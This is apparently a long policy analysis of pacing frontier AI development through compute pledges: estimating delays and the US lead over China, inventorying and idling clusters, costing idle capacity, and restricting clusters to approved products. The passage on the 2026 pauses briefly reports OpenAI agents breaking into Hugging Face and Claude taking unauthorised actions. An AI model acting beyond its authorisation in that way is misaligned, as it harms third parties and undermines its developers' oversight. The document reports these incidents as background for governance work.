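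The AI Futures Project used a forecasting model that does include AI doing the research to project the effect of its floors on customer service and published safety work. The projected floors take effect when a company reaches the "Automated Coder" stage, at which it would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. If the side benefits of the safety work count as extra research, the hypothetical developer would have the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for developing stronger models, and the simple conversion would give a delay of 7.5 months instead of 10.8. Starting the floors earlier mainly postpones the Automated Coder stage and does less to lengthen the period after it, which the project considers more dangerous. A single figure for the delay doesn't show when the extra months come, which matters because safety researchers would have much better models to study and to help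 them in the later period.

A limited developer would also start by dropping the experiments it expected least from, so the first cuts to its compute would slow it less than later ones. But there is no good reason to expect scarcity to make a company unusually inventive. According to ChinaTalk, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI argues that developers with a lot of compute can try more ideas and are at least as likely to find the efficient ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales, so a developer confined to small runs would benefit less from them. The same article says that relaxing some of the assumptions behind efficiency estimates could change the estimates by close to a factor of ten, so the 4.3 months is best read as somewhere between a few months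 and most of a year.

### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

Amodei argues that a slowdown within democracies must not exceed their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

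Comparing 4.3 months with the seven-month lead suggests that an American limit of this size would use up more than half of it. But the seven months measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are today. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time a follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps differ if the follower moves faster or slower once the leader stops. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the question for pacing is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from American work.

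The derived part appears to be large, and it comes mainly from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, and anyone who distils the resulting models gets much of the benefit without paying for that compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

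The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that Chinese developers should lose for lack of compute. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likens this to having four times as many chips, which is the same estimate in different units because two doublings are worth 6.5 months. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream, because followers can also buy training tasks and data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. It concludes that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind without American work to follow.

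If every American developer cut its research compute by 60%, like the invented one, the American advantage would shrink from 16-fold to 6.4-fold, which by these figures is equivalent to a lead of 8.7 months. If drafting still recovered half of that, the lead would be a little over four months, down from 6.5. If drafting remained as good as four times the chips, the lead would be about two months. A 90% cut would leave the United States with only 1.6 times China's compute and a lead of a month at best. These rough estimates assume that China's compute grows at the same rate as America's and that Chinese companies do not move machines from serving customers to research. They are consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it, although a cut as deep as the AI Futures Project's floors would leave little of it.

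That project also considered an even harsher case, in which the United States halts altogether. It puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies could use distillation to approach the existing American models but would then have nothing left to copy. The project accepts that a purely American slowdown can gain a year or so at most, but thinks a year is enough to reduce the danger substantially if companies use it well. For comparison, in one of its illustrations, progress from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes a year and a half at full speed.

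Washington can also lengthen the lead by slowing Chinese developers. A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented machines make up about a third of the compute that China can use for its most advanced models. Losing all of them would set Chinese developers back about two months in ability by the conversion used here, and more for those that depend on renting. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot who said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement.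 Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* points to large stockpiles of Nvidia chips at Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and to middlemen who might lease machines in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

### The case that the lead would be lost

The gap shrank for much of 2026, which counts against the reassuring estimates. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models (those that anyone can download) matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks took developments like these as proof that the United States can't risk slowing AI down with heavy regulation. Mozilla's September figures put open models 4.4 months behind, with a time horizon that doubles every 3.9 months,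 compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, even without an American limit.

Rivals' gains on the leader probably won't continue. A follower that learns by copying can catch up quickly and then find it hard to pass the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly for this reason, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He reportedly told staff that the practice could at best keep closing the gap. By November the trend had turned. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on a widely used index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months.

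American companies are trying to end drafting, which would make an American slowdown riskier. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the United States will start from a longer lead, perhaps the full 13 months. But Chinese progress will then be mostly homegrown and won't slow down just because American progress does, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by about a month.

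Theft could end the lead much faster. The Institute for Progress says that AI companies cannot currently stop a capable state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. If a rival steals the leading models, the lead in models disappears, however many more chips the leader has. But a company that races ahead with poor security also speeds up whoever steals its models. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing development while improving security as fast as possible could leave the United States with a larger lead once models surpass humans.

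The remaining objection is that a mistake could be serious when a few months matter a great deal. If automated research speeds everything up, the first country to achieve it might gain a lead that the other can't close, and according to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in the coding skills that such research needs. Sacks said that "every month counts", but he also pushed to loosen limits on selling Nvidia's chips abroad, which is hard to reconcile with that view. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. The estimates above suggest that American developers would probably stay ahead after a 60% cut lasting a year, but probably not after a complete halt lasting much longer than a year.

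### Rivals at home

A developer that limits only itself will fall behind American competitors long before it falls behind Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, the largest of the five best-equipped developers had 2.8 times as much compute as the smallest at the end of 2025. At a delay of 3.25 months per halving of compute, that gap equals about five months. The hypothetical developer's pledge, which causes a 4.3-month delay, would move a company most of the way from the top of that group to the bottom.

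The customers of a developer under a limit would mostly move to its American rivals, which can offer a model of similar quality straight away. Chinese companies charge less, but according to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI developers together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ChinaTalk also doubts that revenue lost by American developers would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

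One company that refuses to sign can therefore undo most of the slowdown that the others accept. A voluntary limit delays the world's most advanced model only by the gap between the leader and the best company outside the agreement, which may be a few weeks. The outsider may even speed up. Amazon has said that it won't have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so if a signatory gave up rented machines instead of leaving them idle, another customer would soon take them. The Institute for Progress wants any pacing policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies, which a pledge by one developer would do. A law that binds every large American developer would meet this condition, and the remaining concern would be foreign rivals.

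## Listing the clusters and taking some out of service

The hypothetical developer's pledge delays it by about 4.3 months only if North was useful for research, stays off and isn't replaced. Checking any of these conditions requires a dated inventory of every machine the developer can use, including machines it rents or has ordered. The pledge's five lines don't give enough detail for this. East is listed as 150,000 H100-equivalents of "older, mixed chips", which an auditor can't count, and the line for rented capacity omits the owner and the contract's end date.

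### What goes on the list

The list should give the number of chips of each type at each site, because a total in H100-equivalents is calculated from those counts. It should also include serial numbers, which let an auditor notice when a chip from North turns up in another building, and details of memory and network links. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold. The index behind the larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips. An inventory that recorded only arithmetic speed would miss much of the growth in a developer's ability to run AI systems that do research.

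For rented machines, the list should give the landlord, the notice period and any right to expand, because leases change quickly. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 GPUs. By 12 June, SpaceX's prospectus described about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and its newer neighbour, Colossus 2, according to an analysis of both documents in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). An inventory based on the announcement would have been short by about 105,000 GPUs within six weeks.

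A lease leaves records at two companies, so an auditor can compare the two sets. Outsiders often see information from only one of the companies. For example, Anthropic described larger and longer agreements in its October filing, but SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since the prospectus.

For machines on order, the list should give delivery dates and destinations. It should also describe the hardware that was in place before negotiations began. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and a company expecting a cap has the same reason to hurry its orders.

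### Testing the list against outside records

Outsiders can already draw up a rough inventory of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find a site through news and satellite images, study the images alongside building permits and company statements, and then use models to estimate the site's power, chips and cost. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a typical entry, puts a Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for the computers, with four types of Google's own chips and a cost of $9.0 billion. It lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as speculative.

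An auditor can use power draw to check a declared figure only if they also know the chip types. The Omaha site now needs about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects it to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. At those two rates, if North's computers draw 400 megawatts, North could hold anything from about 335,000 to 915,000 H100-equivalents. A developer with the newest chips could declare less than half its capacity, and the figure would still be consistent with its electricity bill.

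Auditors also have to know whether a power figure covers the whole facility or only its computers. At a planned OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, the computers will draw 1.4 gigawatts, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that the whole facility will draw about 2 gigawatts because cooling takes a lot of energy in a hot climate.

Sales records can reveal chips that don't appear in satellite images. Epoch AI keeps separate estimates of how many chips manufacturers have sold, who owns them and who uses them. If everyone's inventories add up to fewer chips than were sold, some chips are missing from the inventories, but the shortfall doesn't show who owns them.

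Outside records of data centres are still incomplete. When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centres, the 13 American sites in it held only about 15% of the H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't cover how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model only to companies. A second team would have trouble reproducing either set of estimates. So outside records are good for catching a false entry about a large, known site, but much weaker for finding sites that the developer leaves off the list.

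### Why the choice of cluster matters

A developer asked to give up some capacity will offer the machines it needs least. SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that even a large cluster can be of little use to its owner. Musk's AI company had built the site for its own model, Grok, and filled it with whatever chips it could get. According to an investment bank's analysis described in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the much faster GB200s. In a large training run, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so the faster chips sit idle waiting for the slower ones. Utilisation was reportedly 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

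Distance was another problem. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had delays linking the site to two others more than ten miles away, and that the network equipment was ageing. SpaceX also had a better place to train. It wrote in its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2.

An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and a GB200 about 2.5 times as fast, so Colossus 1 has the equivalent of roughly 250,000 H100s. At 11% utilisation, these chips do as much training as 69,000 H100s would at 40%. If SpaceX had promised to idle Colossus 1, the 250,000 figure would have overstated the loss to its training by a factor of 3.6. The 11% figure is secondhand, and better software might have raised utilisation, but giving up the site would still have been a small sacrifice.

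The Memphis cluster was worth much more to Anthropic, which wanted it mainly for serving customers, because chips that answer separate questions don't have to stay synchronized. Anthropic used the new capacity to raise the usage limits on Claude, and any customer work that moved to Memphis freed other machines that Anthropic could use for research. The lease therefore did not reduce AI development as a whole, and may have increased it.

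SpaceX can also take the machines back. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and warned that "we might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026). The October terms moved the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March for another. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers or use the capacity for its own models if Anthropic left. A pledge to give up a cluster should therefore require that nobody uses it. If the agreement allows leasing, the machines should count towards the tenant's cap, and the list should include the owner's right to recall them.

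East, with its older, mixed chips, is the invented developer's equivalent of Colossus 1. If an agreement required the developer to idle 150,000 H100-equivalents and let it choose which ones, it would idle East. The simplest remedy is to let the other parties choose from the inventory. Another is to idle whichever cluster ran the largest training job in the previous six months, a rule that is hard to manipulate if the records predate the negotiations. A standard test job could compare clusters more precisely, but a developer hoping to keep a cluster would have an incentive to run the test badly on it.

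### Why additions need a cap

New machines can cancel the effect of idling North even if North stays dark for the whole year. The developer started with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and lost 300,000 from research. If its total grows at the 2.6-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI reports for computing capacity in general, and all the new machines go to research, it makes up the loss in

ln(1.3) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 0.275 years, or about 3.3 months.

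The pledge would then have almost nine months left. This assumes that the developer keeps buying chips as if its whole fleet were in use, which is reasonable if it signed the orders long ago. If purchases grew in proportion to the 600,000 H100-equivalents still running, the recovery would take 5.1 months. Leading developers probably grow faster than the general rate, since Epoch AI finds that compute spending is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips are also available to buy. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice the hypothetical developer's entire fleet.

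A ban on new buildings wouldn't be enough, because developers can also add capacity by installing newer chips in existing ones. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to multiply its computing capacity by 4.5 by 2028 with only two thirds more power, mostly because new chips do more computation per watt. The cap therefore has to count capacity at existing sites as well as new ones. It also needs a rule for repairs, because a developer that replaces each broken chip with a newer model will slowly upgrade the whole cluster. The rule could require each replacement to be no faster than the chip it replaces.

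Machines the developer has already ordered are harder to deal with. It could accept delivery and leave them idle, but at 2.6-fold growth it would end the year with 1,600,000 new H100-equivalents ready to switch on at once, in addition to North's 400,000, and using them would soon recover much of the lost time. Selling the machines would strengthen whoever bought them. Postponing delivery avoids both problems if the supplier agrees to make fewer chips, but otherwise the chips go to the next customer. A cap therefore works much better when it covers all the large buyers.

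### Ways to idle a cluster

An "idle" cluster can be anything from one whose job queue is paused to one that has been scrapped. The methods of idling differ mainly in breakout time, which here means how soon North could do useful training again.

The lightest method is a scheduling hold, in which the software that assigns jobs to chips stops accepting any for North. Everything stays on, and an engineer can lift the hold with a command. The evidence is mostly the developer's own logs, though a power meter gives some support because idle chips draw far less power than busy ones. Powering the machines down gives better evidence, since consumption falls almost to zero. If the site has its own gas turbines, they need meters as well.

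Disconnecting the network removes the links between racks but leaves the chips running. This prevents large pretraining runs but little else. *The Closing Window* notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Research agents and much of reinforcement learning could continue inside single racks, so disconnection alone leaves North restricted at most.

Seals are tamper-evident tags on circuit breakers, rack doors or network ports. An inspector who finds them unbroken knows that nobody has tampered with those points since the last visit, but the seals don't disable anything.

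Technicians could go further and remove the optical transceivers, small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light for the fibre links, and leave them with an outside custodian. The developer can buy more, so the inventory has to include spare transceivers.

Moving the chips to a guarded warehouse takes longer to reverse. If each of North's chips is worth 2.5 H100s, North has 160,000 chips, or about 2,200 racks of 72. Colossus 1 gives an idea of how fast they could be reinstalled. According to Nvidia, training there began 19 days after the first rack arrived, and the whole 100,000-GPU project took 122 days. Moving the chips also leaves North's building empty, with power and cooling ready for newer chips, which is one more reason to cap additions.

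An agreement might hold destruction in reserve in case the deal fails. If a cluster is destroyed, the developer can only buy another. Replacing North would cost about $7 billion to $18 billion, including the building, based on Omaha's estimated cost per unit of capacity now and in 2028.

| Method | Proof | Cost besides lost use | Effect on hardware | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling hold | Developer's logs, lower power use | Standby electricity | None | Minutes to hours |
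| Power-down | Meters, heat images | Upkeep of cooling system | Some parts fail at restart | Days to two weeks |
| Network disconnection | Inspection of cables and switches | Labour | Some damage to connectors | One to four weeks |
| Seals | Unbroken seals at each visit | Inspectors' time | None | Adds almost nothing |
| Removal of parts | Custodian's count | Labour, storage | Some handling damage | Weeks, or months if the developer must buy new parts |
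| Storage elsewhere | Serial numbers in the warehouse | Transport, guards, insurance | More handling damage | Two to four months |
| Destruction | Witnesses at the scrapping | Price of new chips | Total loss | Delivery time of new chips |

The breakout times are rough estimates for North, based on the work involved. Spare parts and trained staff on site would shorten them.

Breakout time matters only relative to how quickly others notice and respond. At full use, North takes 72 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. Suppose the developer has powered it down and inspectors come every three months. The developer could start work the day after a visit, spend two weeks restarting North, and finish the run on day 86, just before the inspectors return. If outsiders could read a live meter, they would know on the first day and have almost three months to respond. A cheap method with fast detection can protect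 the other parties about as well as a warehouse with slow inspections. It protects less well against experiments, which can produce useful results within days.

For a one-year pledge among companies, powering clusters down, with sealed breakers and a live meter, is probably the best value. States that trust each other less may want stronger measures. *The Closing Window* treats switching off or disconnecting chips under inspection by a rival as a last resort, for when no one trusts subtler monitoring, because the owner loses all the income from inference.

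### What a month of idleness costs

The Colossus lease provides a market price, but dividing the rent by the site's GPU count gives more than twice the correct figure. Constantin gives the rent for Colossus 1 as $1.25 billion a month, which comes to about $5,700 for each of the site's 220,000 GPUs. At that price, a month of North, taken as 400,000 H100s, would be worth $2.3 billion.

The rent actually covered about 325,000 GPUs at both sites, as Cape Fear Advisors found, or $3,850 per GPU. Many of these are faster than an H100. If the 105,000 at Colossus 2 are all of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Tom's Hardware describes that site, the lease covered a little over 510,000 H100-equivalents. Then

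$1.25 billion ÷ 512,500 ≈ $2,440 per H100-equivalent per month

400,000 × $2,440 ≈ $980 million per month for North.

Tom's Hardware also reports the investment bank's estimate that Colossus 1 alone could earn $5–6 billion a year, which implies $670–800 million a month for North. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month under the October agreements once SpaceX has delivered everything, but that figure can't be used to settle the difference because the price per chip can't be calculated without a chip count.

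So leaving North idle costs between $0.7 billion and $1 billion a month, or $8–12 billion over the year. For comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total computing bill for July to September 2026 at just under $10 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month. At 400 megawatts and an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, the developer saves only about $18 million a month on electricity, around 2% of the rent.

This is the income the developer forgoes by not renting North out. It has already paid for the chips, so it has no new bill to pay, whereas a developer that idles rented machines has to keep paying rent on them. The forgone rent is also a low estimate of what North is worth to its owner, because a company that keeps 400,000 H100-equivalents for research when it could rent them out presumably expects to gain more than the rent.

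### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, and neither company's announcement identified a cluster that it had switched off.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described its slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Separately, right after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models in jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then cleared those jobs to resume one by one. Many jobs involving Astra, its strongest model at the time, were also waiting for more secure environments.

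Some press accounts made the pause sound broader than OpenAI did. The Reuters report in The Standard said OpenAI had paused all training on Astra, but OpenAI wrote that some Astra training already met the new requirements. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI hasn't said how it used the machines during the pause. Some of the capacity probably went to the smaller runs and some to monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the compute used by the inference being monitored. Outsiders could not verify the pause. They could not even date it, because OpenAI did not answer when Reuters asked for the start date of the two weeks.

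Anthropic's first slowdown came after Claude took unauthorised actions. The company paused some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, while it added real-time monitoring. It also assigned pretraining researchers to security work and moved about 150 product engineers to teams such as security and privacy, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Moving researchers away from pretraining may slow it, but others can still use their chips.

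The longer delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to allow work on security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and adding that no incident had prompted it. A commenter there asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the compute for their post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic hasn't given the public a way to tell. If the invented developer used North for post-training during such a delay, its research compute would stay at 500,000 H100-equivalents throughout.

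Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it also mentions that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing to investors. A false statement there carries legal risk, so Anthropic very likely did move the date. The outside evaluators Anthropic has started to admit might be able to confirm this, but Zvi reports that developers are giving such evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised.

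Both companies made a real sacrifice by pausing, and the extra time may well have made their models safer. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A pledge to idle North for 12 months, with a public meter, would come much closer to that than either pause did, because competitors could see when it started and whether it was still in force.

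### Iran's idle centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers had nearly all the parts of such an arrangement. Under it, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. Of the 1,044 left at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, 696 stood idle, and Iran could use the other 348 only to make stable isotopes for medicine and industry. Iran was to keep all uranium out of the plant for 15 years, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checking.

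The surplus machines went into monitored storage at another site, and Iran could take them out only to replace broken ones. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

In the invented pledge, North corresponds to the 696 idle centrifuges and South to the 348 on other work. Inspectors had an advantage at Fordow, however, because a centrifuge needs uranium to do anything forbidden, and uranium leaves traces that they can detect long afterwards. A chip needs only electricity and data, and it keeps no trace of past jobs. The longer breakout time also depended on Iran shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad. A developer's equivalent of that stockpile is a half-trained model with its data and code. Unless the pledge covers these, the developer can keep them while North is switched off and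 continue from the same point when North restarts.

The deal collapsed for political reasons. The United States withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. In November 2019, it announced that it would put uranium into the centrifuges at Fordow, and did so within days. In early 2021, it began enriching to a higher level there and ended the extra inspections the deal had required. By 2023, an American official estimated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Fordow.

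Iran restarted the centrifuges at Fordow so quickly because they were intact and in place, as North's chips would be after a power-down. Iran had disabled its unfinished reactor at Arak much more thoroughly, by removing the core and filling it with concrete, and never brought the reactor into operation. Even so, it had prepared to undo the work. Its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said in 2019 that Iran had secretly bought replacements for the tubes it filled with concrete.

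## Confining clusters to particular products

The invented pledge leaves South switched on, so restricting it is much cheaper than idling it. South's 250,000 H100-equivalents are worth about $420 million to $610 million a month at the rents used to price North, and the developer can keep earning from them. But South can go back to research as soon as somebody reassigns it. If all of it went back, research would have 450,000 H100-equivalents instead of 200,000, and the pledge would delay the developer by about two weeks instead of 4.3 months.

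### Why one chip does both jobs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per model parameter. Training starts with the same calculation, on text whose next token is already known. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, which is running the model to produce text.

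Training also needs more memory than running a model. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on 25 H100s. The usual training method stores a correction for every parameter as well, along with running averages of past corrections. This brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, so training the same model needs at least 200 H100s.

Training and inference differ most in how much the chips must communicate. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, all the GPUs exchange results at the end of every training step. For the trillion-parameter model, this means combining about 2 terabytes of corrections. In inference, each group of chips that holds one copy of the model exchanges a lot of data internally but needs almost nothing from other groups, because it serves its own customers. The data leaving a group is mostly text, at about four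 bytes a token.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the customer's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, they write the answer one token at a time, and for each token they have to read the model's parameters and the conversation's stored context from memory. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but decoding for a single customer needs only about one operation per byte. Operators therefore serve many customers together to keep the chip busy, and a chip meant for decoding benefits more from fast memory than from fast arithmetic.

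GPUs offer fast arithmetic, memory and links, so "what works for training works for inference", as Stratechery puts it. Prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, is nearly the same calculation as the first part of a training step. Power readings may help to distinguish training from inference, which *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) investigates on an Nvidia H200. But reinforcement learning would still be a problem, because the attempts a model makes at a task during training are inference, just as its answers to customers are.

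### What a permitted product has to specify

The pledge restricts South to "existing chat and coding products" without defining them. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. An agreement should therefore identify the model by its hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if any parameter changes. It also needs a procedure for repairs, since the developer may have to correct a dangerous fault quickly.

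The customers should be people and organisations that the developer neither owns nor pays. Otherwise a subsidiary or contractor could buy South's output and pass it to the research department. The parties also have to decide whether rival AI developers may buy the output, since those rivals could train on it.

A cap on volume, measured in tokens or H100-equivalents, limits how much work the developer can describe as customer service. It also gives an auditor a figure to compare with usage records and bills.

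Fine-tuning needs its own limit. Many developers let customers train a model further on their own examples. This is training, even if most of the jobs are small. MIRI's draft treaty would allow 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model. At 40% utilisation, South performs 10^20 FLOP a second and would reach that figure in about 17 minutes. It could then start on the next customer's version. Capping fine-tuning at a share of the cluster, say 1%, would be much tighter.

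Internal use is harder to settle, because the developer's engineers probably build the next model with the same coding product that South serves to customers. Ansari cites an analysis which found that the EU AI Act covers AI systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has yet worked out how the Act's obligations would apply to running them. The simplest rule would bar staff from using South. They would then have to run their AI assistants on the unrestricted clusters, leaving less capacity for experiments.

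### Schedulers and lists of approved models

The table lists ways a developer can enforce these definitions, from weakest to strongest, with rough estimates of how long each would take to apply to South.

| Means | Does it exist? | Time needed | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms and job scheduler | Yes | Days | Machines stand idle when demand is low |
| List of approved models | In software | Weeks, or years for a secure hardware version | Updates wait for approval |
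| Fixed sets of chips | No | Years | Slow links for large scientific jobs |
| Inference-only retrofit | The parts do | Weeks to months | Less efficient service |
| Hardware that checks rules | No | 5.5 to 8 years | Unknown loss of speed, and outsiders may be able to disable chips |
| Inference-only chips | Partly | Years | Little or no flexibility when models change |

The developer can set South's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, to accept only jobs from the permitted products. If the cluster is rented, its owner can write the same restriction into the lease and cut off a tenant who breaks it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such control by cloud companies as deployable now and notes that they already use it widely. But the invented developer owns South, so it runs the scheduler that enforces its own promise. The main drawback is lost flexibility. If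 demand for chat halves at night, 125,000 H100-equivalents that researchers could have used sit idle.

A server can enforce a list of approved models by calculating the hash of each model it loads and refusing to run any model whose hash is not on the list. *The Closing Window* describes monitoring inference, once dangerous models exist, either by looking for prohibited kinds of work or by verifying that the chips run only approved models. The list is easier to apply because nobody has to judge what a job is for.

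A list also hinders reinforcement learning. Each round of training changes the model's parameters and therefore its hash, so South couldn't generate attempts for a model in training unless somebody approved every new version. South could still generate data with the approved model.

The developer could install such a check within weeks, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's software. A stronger version would use confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets a chip sign a statement about the software it is running. Serving a large model takes many GPUs, however, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that the feature did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

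### Limiting the links between chips

A fixed set is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. One set is enough to run a large model, but training a frontier model takes many sets working together, and the slow links between them would slow the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version that would limit communication outside the set to less than 1 gigabyte a second, which was first raised in a US Commerce Department request for comment.

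The effect depends on whether the limit applies to each set or to each chip. Suppose many sets of 72 chips train the trillion-parameter model over 50,000 steps. If each set gets 1 gigabyte a second in total, moving 2 terabytes of corrections at each step takes at least 2,000 seconds, and the transfers for the whole run take more than three years. If each chip gets 1 gigabyte a second, the 72 chips split the transfer, which then takes about 28 seconds per step, or 16 days for the run.

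No chips with built-in limits of this kind exist, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the idea speculative. It found no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training but still allow legitimate scientific computing. Developers are learning to train with less communication. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. The model in the example is a hundred times larger, but a limit that works today may soon stop working as these methods improve.

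An owner can get a similar effect in an existing data centre by changing the network instead of the chips. Technicians would keep the fast links inside each rack, remove those between racks, and install slow connections for customers' questions and answers. These connections can be very slow. Suppose South serves a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at 10% utilisation. It then produces

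250,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 125 million tokens per second.

At four bytes a token, South's answers total half a gigabyte a second. Training the trillion-parameter model would require moving thousands of times that much data at every step. Prompts, images and files add to the customers' traffic, but the difference is so large that a limit that prevents training could still leave plenty of room for them.

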